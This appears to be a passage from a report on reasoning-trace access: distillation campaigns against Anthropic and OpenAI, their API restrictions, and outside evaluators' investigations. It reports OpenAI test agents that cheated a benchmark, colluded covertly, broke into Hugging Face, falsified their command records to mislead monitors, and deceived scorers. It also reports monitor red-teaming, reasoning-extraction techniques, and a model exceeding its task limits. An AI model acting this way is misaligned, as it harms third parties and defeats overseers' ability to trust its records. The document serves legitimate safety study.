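Such accusations predate the 2026 restrictions. Just Security, a law and policy site, recounts that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people they linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on February 23, was the first detailed account with figures for each company. It describes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

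| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence specific to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive replies | Request metadata led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that fitted its published product plans |

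Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. The companies gained access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in all three attributions. They also rest on matching network addresses and, in some cases, on sightings of the same actors by other companies. The post describes this evidence but doesn't include it, so readers have to trust the company's judgment.

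Hidden reasoning was a small part of what these campaigns sought. MiniMax accounts for roughly four-fifths of the exchanges, and it targeted code and tool calls, which every paying customer can see. DeepSeek did seek reasoning, and got some by asking Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. This resembles trace inversion, except that the teacher model writes the reasoning itself. Encryption can't prevent it because Claude is writing new text. Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces in a later phase.

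The campaign that OpenAI disclosed on September 30 did target hidden traces, exploiting the flaw that let encrypted blocks work outside their own conversations. It began on July 1 and peaked on July 24 and 25, when more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests, 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI's figure counts attempts and doesn't show how many succeeded. Users averaged about four requests each, so few of these accounts would have looked unusual on their own. OpenAI judged that people connected with Moonshot were at the core of the campaign.

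Outsiders have few ways to check such claims. Panfilov and colleagues included an exploratory probe of Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose reasoning anyone can read. But even if two models' traces closely resembled each other, outsiders couldn't tell from that who collected the training data or how, because a model can learn another model's patterns from text that is already public.

In September, American security agencies issued a joint warning about six Chinese companies, including the three that Anthropic had named. On September 9, China's Ministry of Commerce said the allegations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. An article from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai had described distillation the same way in May. Anthropic agrees that distillation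 is common and legitimate, and says that leading companies routinely distill their own models. It objects to false accounts and broken terms of service, which the ministry's point about the technique doesn't address.

The number of exchanges is also weak evidence of how much the accused companies gained, which Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats as the core question. Anthropic has a stake in a high estimate. The company supports American limits on chip exports to China and argues that Chinese progress depends in significant part on copied abilities. If that is true, the progress would not show that the limits have failed.

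### Anthropic's restrictions

Anthropic's main change to the API is called preserved thinking. When a developer sends back an encrypted block of reasoning, the API checks that everything before it is unchanged since Claude produced the block, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the list of tools and all the messages. Anthropic explains that without this check, a user could edit the text before a block and get Claude to print the reasoning inside.

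The rule applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to API accounts created since August 31, 2026, because Anthropic sees the most abuse from new accounts. This spares established customers, but it also exempts any distiller who controls an older account.

Blocks from Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 also work only in the account that created them or a linked one, such as another account of the same organization. This protects people who share transcripts and stops a distiller from using collected blocks in a new account after a ban. If a block comes from an unrelated account, the API drops it and still returns a response.

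A third restriction applies when developers switch models. Opus 5.5 can't read reasoning blocks from the more capable Fable 5.1, so a developer who starts a hard task on Fable 5.1 and moves to Opus 5.5 to save money loses the reasoning so far. On Anthropic's own API, Fable 5.1 can read blocks from Opus 5.5.

On six recent models, Anthropic may also refuse prompts that try to get Claude's internal reasoning into the visible answer. It tells developers to read the summaries instead. These refusals are labeled "reasoning_extraction", so developers can at least distinguish them from refusals about dangerous subjects.

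Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) reports early evidence suggesting that the combined effect of its safeguards is to reduce the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. A Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), gives the same result as a 10- to 100-fold drop in extracted reasoning tokens. Anthropic can only count the extraction it notices, so the true reduction may be smaller.

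Safeguards against extraction also affect legitimate customers. According to 许, the classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, which could still mean up to 100 failures a month for a business that sends 100,000 requests. Since September 24, Anthropic has again charged for requests blocked by safeguards that meet the 0.1% standard, so the business would pay for those failures too. Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning also get lower usage limits. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attack.

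### OpenAI's restrictions

OpenAI described its own defenses in the November post. It uses attacks that once worked to train its models to refuse attempts to extract their reasoning, while still answering ordinary requests for an explanation. One classifier checks inputs and another checks outputs. The output classifier also checks the values that the model passes to outside tools, because a reasoning trace could leak through a tool call without appearing in the answer.

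GPT-6.2 models also tie each piece of reasoning to the messages before it. If one of those messages changes, the API discards the reasoning that follows. Older models with weaker protection can no longer read newer models' traces.

To test all this, OpenAI set six AI models to work as attackers. They could change tactics in response to what they saw, but saw only what an outside customer would. 日本時事新聞 gives their average success rates:

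| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra, defenses at release | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning about the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The two columns differ in both the model and the defenses, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. OpenAI has started applying some of the new defenses to the older model too.

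The rate fell from 54.0% to 0.2%, a factor of 270, but an attacker would now target reasoning about the current question, where the rate is 0.9%. The effective reduction is therefore a factor of 60, which is still large. If someone repeated the July peak of 16,000 requests and each request counted as one attempt, they would get about 8,600 traces at 54.0% and about 144 at 0.9%. Seven such bursts at the lower rate would yield as many traces as *s1* used, if the accounts stayed active that long.

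They might not, because OpenAI also looks for groups of accounts that act together and closes them in batches. It takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week and shares what it learns with other providers. Looking for groups helps because no single account in July sent very much. Javaheri and colleagues likewise think defenses that examine whole batches of requests could work better than those that protect each response.

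日本時事新聞 points out that OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, didn't publish how often its defenses block legitimate requests. The 0.2% figure is hard to judge without that information, because a system that refused every question about reasoning would score even better.

OpenAI's revised usage policies, which took effect on the same day, forbid customers from using its models or their output to build a competing model, whether by writing training data, grading answers or selecting examples. The policies now explicitly prohibit trying to extract protected reasoning, even by people who aren't training a model. Companies need approval before they resell direct access to OpenAI's models, but developers don't need it to build the models into an app.

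### What an edited message now costs

Suppose the cooking app keeps each user's preferences in its system prompt. The model responds to the first question with a 2,000-token trace and a 150-token answer. The user then switches from cups to grams and asks the 30-token follow-up. The app changes one word of the system prompt and sends the whole conversation back, including the encrypted block.

| Request | What the developer gets | Input tokens, without the system prompt |
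|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, normal settings | An error and no answer | None used for an answer |
| Claude Fable 5.2, with permission to drop blocks | An answer written without the old trace, and a list of the dropped blocks | 220 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | An answer written without the old trace | 220 |
| Either model, with the system prompt unchanged and the new preference in the latest message | An answer written with the old trace | 2,220, plus the preference |

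Dropping the trace makes the input cheaper, but the model may have to work out the recipe again, which costs more and makes the user wait longer. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, costs $0.75 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, so sending an old 2,000-token trace costs 0.15 cents and writing a new one of the same length costs 0.9 cents.

This hardly matters for a recipe, but it can for an agent that repairs software. The agent may make 40 tool calls in one task, and its developer may shorten old results to save space. Shortening the fifth result makes the reasoning behind the next 35 calls fail the check. The agent can then see what it did but not why, and may repeat an approach it had already rejected.

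Both companies advise developers to leave the conversation history unchanged and add new information at the end. Developers can shorten a long conversation with the provider's own tool, which replaces old messages with a summary and keeps later reasoning valid. Leaving the history unchanged also lets the provider reuse its earlier processing of the same text and charge less for it. But developers who wrote their own software to shorten conversations have to adapt it, and they become more dependent on one provider. Some edits also have no good substitute. For example, removing a password from an early message requires changing the history, so the developer loses the later reasoning.

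### The safety argument and the customer's loss

Both companies justify these measures mainly on safety grounds. A student model can copy a teacher model's skill at finding software flaws or assisting biological research without copying the teacher's refusals. Anthropic cites Zhipu, another Chinese company, which it says distilled leading American models' cyber abilities during development. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3, an open model from Zhipu, was more than twice as capable with attack code as its predecessor. This improvement fits Anthropic's account, but Zhipu's own research could also explain it.

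OpenAI's experiment strengthens the argument. The teacher did only authorized programming and defensive work, yet students trained on its full traces became better at exploiting known flaws than students trained on summaries. If training on ordinary coding traces also improves the ability to carry out attacks, hiding only the passages about weapons would not be enough. This gives OpenAI a safety reason to protect traces that look harmless, at least in programming.

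The claim that distilled models lack safeguards is less certain, since the company that trains a distilled model can add its own. Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, refused harmful requests more often than most models until Struppek and colleagues prefilled its responses. The danger comes more from releasing a capable model in a form that lets anyone remove its safeguards than from a lack of safeguards.

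Commercial interest explains the measures at least as well. Anthropic says that distillation gives competitors powerful abilities for a fraction of the time and cost. It also says that it has given up "meaningful" revenue by turning away distillers, whose traffic amounted to trillions of tokens, and that the industry's incentives favor doing nothing. That is true in the short run, but in the long run a company that sells access to the best models has a strong reason to refuse customers who are building a replacement. OpenAI's policy also suggests a commercial motive, because it forbids using the output to build a competing model on any subject, however harmless.

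O'Shei (2026), a developer, objects in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need them to follow what an agent is doing. In O'Shei's view, the trace often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, and without it a bad process runs longer before anyone notices. Baker and colleagues' experiment supports this, since their monitor missed far more cheating without the trace.

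However, OpenAI had already hidden its original reasoning traces in 2024, so the November changes removed little that customers could officially read. They mainly stopped customers from getting the reasoning by asking the model for it, a method that never guaranteed a true account. Developers can still check an agent's actions and read its summaries.

Hiding reasoning traces hurts customers more than it hurts a determined rival. A rival can train on invented traces, and Zhang and colleagues say it makes no practical difference whether these match what the closed model wrote. A developer who wants to know why an agent deleted a file needs the original trace, because only the original can contain the agent's own reason.

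## What outside evaluators and researchers are allowed to read

Customers can't officially read the original reasoning traces of the leading commercial models, but a few outsiders can. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models along with the full traces. In August, METR read about 1,300 records of OpenAI agents, many of which had attacked another company's servers. The companies agreed to this voluntarily, and most researchers have no such arrangement.

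### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, and many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack the model-sharing website Hugging Face.

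For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked for six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and full reasoning trace. The investigators could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

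About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. METR could not ask this model questions or rerun it under different conditions because OpenAI had deactivated it after the attack.

Most of the transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search them and then read selected passages themselves. The work used about $400,000 of free API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. Sol was also the model behind the other 5% of the agents. METR found that Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, one agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and Sol's report did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not catch Sol lying but could not rule it out.

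### What the agents' reasoning revealed

METR could have reconstructed much of the attack without the reasoning traces. The agents used their message board to announce discoveries, assign work and ask for volunteers, so the messages and recorded commands show the order of events and roughly how many agents joined. The traces were more useful for learning about the agents' goals and knowledge.

| Question | Actions and messages | Reasoning traces |
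|---|---|---|
| Why did agents attack Hugging Face? | They took credentials and private datasets | Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the scoring program or access to it |
| Did they know that the attack was outside their task? | They rarely held back | Many wrote that it was, and some questioned whether it was ethical |
| Did they consider alerting a person? | No agent tried to | Only three to six agents considered it |
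| Whom did they want to deceive? | Some falsified records and mislabeled malicious files | Mostly automated scoring and security checks, and very rarely people |

The first row changed the explanation of the attack. The technology news site The Decoder had summarized OpenAI's initial account as a break-in to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR concluded that most agents were more interested in how the scoring worked than in the solutions. They had already figured out how to produce the secret strings but believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a string obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check.

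This difference matters for prevention because better protection for the solutions would not have stopped agents that already had their answers and wanted to make them look legitimate. The evidence is not clear-cut, though, since 89 of the same 100 agents also wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and METR did not have time to check Sol's classifications in detail. The agents also discussed the imagined scorer on the message board, so an investigator without the traces might have reached the same conclusion more slowly.

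The second and third rows depend more on the traces. One agent wrote that the user had authorized only the target server, not Hugging Face's systems. Another recognized the attack as malicious and decided not to take part. In a log of actions, that agent would look the same as one busy with something else.

The traces also helped because some agents had learned to falsify the record of their own actions. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows the output "SPOOFTEST". In its trace, the agent expressed excitement that the trick had worked. METR found clear evidence of falsification in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. This technique could mislead a monitor that relies on recorded actions.

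METR found only small and obvious tests of the technique, and an agent had to take visible steps to set it up, so a careful reader of the actions could also have noticed it. But the agents did not seem to try to falsify their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train models on their traces, so the agents had not learned to guard against a scorer reading them. If so, the break-in supports OpenAI's original argument against training on traces. The agents may also have taken the idea from the paper that describes ExploitGym.

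Traces are weaker evidence that the agents rarely tried to deceive people. An agent could have planned to deceive someone without writing the plan down, and Sol could have missed a written plan or described it too kindly. METR says its searches can't rule out stronger examples, especially if there were only a few.

### How more transcripts changed the findings

OpenAI initially planned a two-day visit. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts and received about 200 more during the visit. OpenAI had selected these transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. On the second visit, METR took a random sample of messages and tried to find the agents that had written them. Most of these agents were missing, and OpenAI's own larger check suggested that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity.

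For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. OpenAI had selected them with a simple search for agents that used the main message board. METR repeated its test and traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that sent them, and six more to a likely author. The investigators learned only on this visit that agents had successfully falsified some of their commands.

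A simple calculation shows why small samples are risky. During the first visit, METR looked for deception in 10 to 30 transcripts at a time. If 1% of all transcripts contained an attempt to deceive OpenAI's staff, the chance that a random sample of 30 would include none of them is

0.99³⁰ ≈ 74%

The full set would contain about 13 such transcripts. An evaluator who receives a few dozen traces can learn how a model usually reasons, but is likely to miss rare misbehavior, which may be the most dangerous kind.

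### The terms of the investigation

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the period from June 26 to July 13, including which models took part, how they reasoned, and whether they tried to conceal their actions. The agreement excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. It also excluded later events, although the agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

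METR could describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages from the reasoning traces. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. According to METR, the report notes any other removal that mattered to the conclusions.

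METR took no payment apart from the API credits. But it knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. It stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that this concern influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. Any evaluator that needs a company's permission to return has the same incentive.

The investigators also lost access to the transcripts when they left the building, so they could not always check details when writing parts of the report elsewhere. For instance, they found a trace in which an agent agreed to sacrifice its own task for an experiment, but could not confirm afterwards that the agent had followed through.

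OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* credits METR and Redwood Research with informing the company's own analysis. METR did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims.

### Testing the system that reads the traces

The Hugging Face investigators read traces after the attack. Outsiders also have to examine OpenAI's monitoring to find out whether the company would notice misbehavior in time. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), by David Rein of METR and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, describes a test of this kind that ran from July 21 to August 11.

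They had access to OpenAI's internal code and documentation, and to the prompts and settings of the monitors used to detect misbehavior by agents. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They wanted to know how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored, and whether an agent could turn off or get around the monitoring. They found several weaknesses that could have let agents escape monitoring, and described them in a 61-page report for OpenAI's researchers and security staff.

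An outsider who could only read traces would have had difficulty answering either question. A clear confession in a trace doesn't help if the monitor never receives the trace. To calculate the share of activity that OpenAI monitored, the testers needed to know about the activity it didn't monitor, and they could learn about that only from the company's internal systems.

The test covered the monitoring system as it stood on July 21, not the changes OpenAI was then making. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but that METR has not evaluated this claim. Checking the fixes would require another evaluation after this short one.

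Anthropic had allowed a similar test earlier in the year. METR (2026) reported in March that Rein had spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, with substantial access to information and staff. Rein found several new weaknesses, but none that severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic went further in October and gave METR's researchers employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews.

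### Evaluations of the newest models

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the broadest example of outsiders reading hidden traces, because four competing companies took part. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time, including the raw traces. METR used this access to assess the risk from agents that the companies run internally. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of incidents of misbehavior across the major AI companies. Google offers its customers only summaries, but it let METR read full traces from a model that may not have been public.

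Outside evaluators who test a model before its release don't always get such access. When AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, it didn't even receive all the summaries it had planned to use for monitoring, though it could still report on Astra's actions. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst's review of the release, says AISI found that Astra went beyond the limits of its task in a minority of cases, even when the instructions stated those limits clearly. These actions included simulated supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that others rely on.

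Apollo Research, another independent evaluator, also tested Astra for the system card. It found that Astra falsified data much less often than Sol but recognized much more often in its reasoning that it was being tested. The news site Forkast reports that Astra did so in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. This makes the lower falsification rate harder to interpret, because a model may behave better when it recognizes a test.

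The true share could be higher than 41.1%, since a model can recognize a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. But an evaluator who saw only actions and answers would have had little reason to suspect that the model recognized any tests. AISI's result shows that evaluators can detect some misbehavior from actions, but Apollo's shows that they may need to read the reasoning to judge how much to trust good behavior.

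### What other researchers can read

A university researcher without a special agreement gets the same summaries as any other customer. The alternatives are open-weight models, whose traces anyone can study, and cooperation with a company. METR (2026) describes such cooperation in a January post on early monitoring experiments. An agent had to carry out a hidden side task while a monitor expected it to be working on something else. OpenAI supplied reasoning traces from some of its models, which let METR study whether they help a monitor catch the side task.

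In 2025, Anthropic offered full traces through its sales team, but that offer appears to have lapsed, judging by the company's current documentation. A private contract might still provide access, but researchers can't count on getting one.

Some of the most detailed public evidence about commercial reasoning traces comes from Panfilov and colleagues, who recovered them through a security flaw. That flaw is now fixed, and under OpenAI's revised usage policies, a researcher who exploited a new one would risk losing access.

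Studies of open-weight models can't fully replace this work, because they don't show what the companies' own summarizers leave out. Some projects would also need substantial funding, not just access to the text. Few university groups could have paid for the $400,000 of computing that METR used to search its transcripts.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The 2025 position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, with Korbak and Balesni as lead authors, urged companies to preserve their ability to monitor traces.

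The two sides disagree about the reason for the firings. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes OpenAI as saying that the three researchers committed a "breach of trust" and violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

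Korbak reported being told that the reason for the firing was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak responded that talking to METR was part of the job. According to a letter from the three researchers, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

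Outsiders cannot tell from the public statements whether OpenAI was justified in punishing the researchers. A company can have good reason to punish the disclosure of trade secrets, and the researchers could have broken a rule even if they meant to improve safety. But OpenAI has not said what information they mishandled, so other employees may not know what they are allowed to share.

That uncertainty matters to evaluators because they depend on a company's staff as well as its files. The Hugging Face investigators needed OpenAI's researchers to explain how the company had selected the transcripts, and learned from that explanation what was missing. An employee who fears dismissal may answer an evaluator's question without suggesting a better one. The three researchers said they feared that communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. They also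 urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors into the company.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made that promise on September 12, when he pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Embedded evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months, so they can follow a model through training and internal use instead of testing a finished version from outside.

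OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The company's protocols provide for a secure on-site environment and set procedures for resolving disputes, talking to employees and publishing results.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the longest of the arrangements with published details. Six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors. One of their four topics is whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can tell whether a negative result means that Apollo Research looked everywhere and found nothing or that it could not look.

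Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower project. Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests to see how well the tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots and the choice of partners, but argues that the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge because the evaluators don't have employee-level access. A dispute over the limits soon followed. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that, according to Apollo Research, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, so Apollo Research might be unable to reach a definite conclusion. It could still make the problem public, which was the purpose of the agreement on publishing limits, but that agreement did not give it the missing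 access.

### Proposals for wider access

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* asked companies to measure how well monitors can read their models' reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train and release models. OpenAI now publishes such measurements in its system cards. Outsiders can learn from these results without seeing any traces, but they have to trust the company's choice of tests and examples.

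According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that companies systematically log agent misbehavior like the Hugging Face attack and investigate the most serious cases in depth, including the agents' motives and how training produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct these investigations or at least review them. The August investigation fell short of METR's own proposal because it covered motives but not training.

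Regulation could make access less dependent on companies' goodwill. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with EU law, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the code for not specifying what this means. It notes that evaluators often have limited model access, information and time, which can make their evaluations less rigorous. METR faced all three limits on its first visit to OpenAI, and its findings improved as OpenAI relaxed them.

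Companies have three main objections to wider access. One is that reasoning traces can reveal trade secrets. This concern is real because agents reason about the systems they run on. In the Hugging Face transcripts, agents discussed the size of their budgets and how often their environments restarted, and OpenAI removed such details from METR's report. But the risk is mainly a reason to limit what evaluators publish. METR's investigators read the passages in full and could still describe most of what they had learned.

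Privacy is a bigger obstacle when the traces come from customers. The Hugging Face transcripts came from OpenAI's own tests, so the company could share them without asking customers. Traces from ordinary use can contain medical details or passwords, and under zero-data-retention agreements the provider doesn't keep them. Evaluators can avoid most of this problem by studying internal agents and test runs, though they may then miss misbehavior that occurs only in real use.

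The third objection is misuse. The transcripts record working attacks on a real company, and releasing them publicly would help other attackers. Full traces would also help competitors train their own models. These dangers are much smaller if a few vetted people read the traces on the AI provider's premises and can't take copies. The main drawback is that evaluators can't recheck their evidence later and other researchers can't repeat the analysis.

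Panfilov and colleagues' proposal to stop encrypting the traces of older models would let those other researchers compare summaries with the original reasoning without having to look for a security flaw. Providers could limit the change to new requests, so that it would not expose secrets in sessions that people have already published, and could still withhold passages on dangerous subjects. Competitors would benefit too, since even an older model's traces can be valuable training data. Good results from an older model's traces might also give false reassurance about its successor, since Astra was harder to monitor than Sol.
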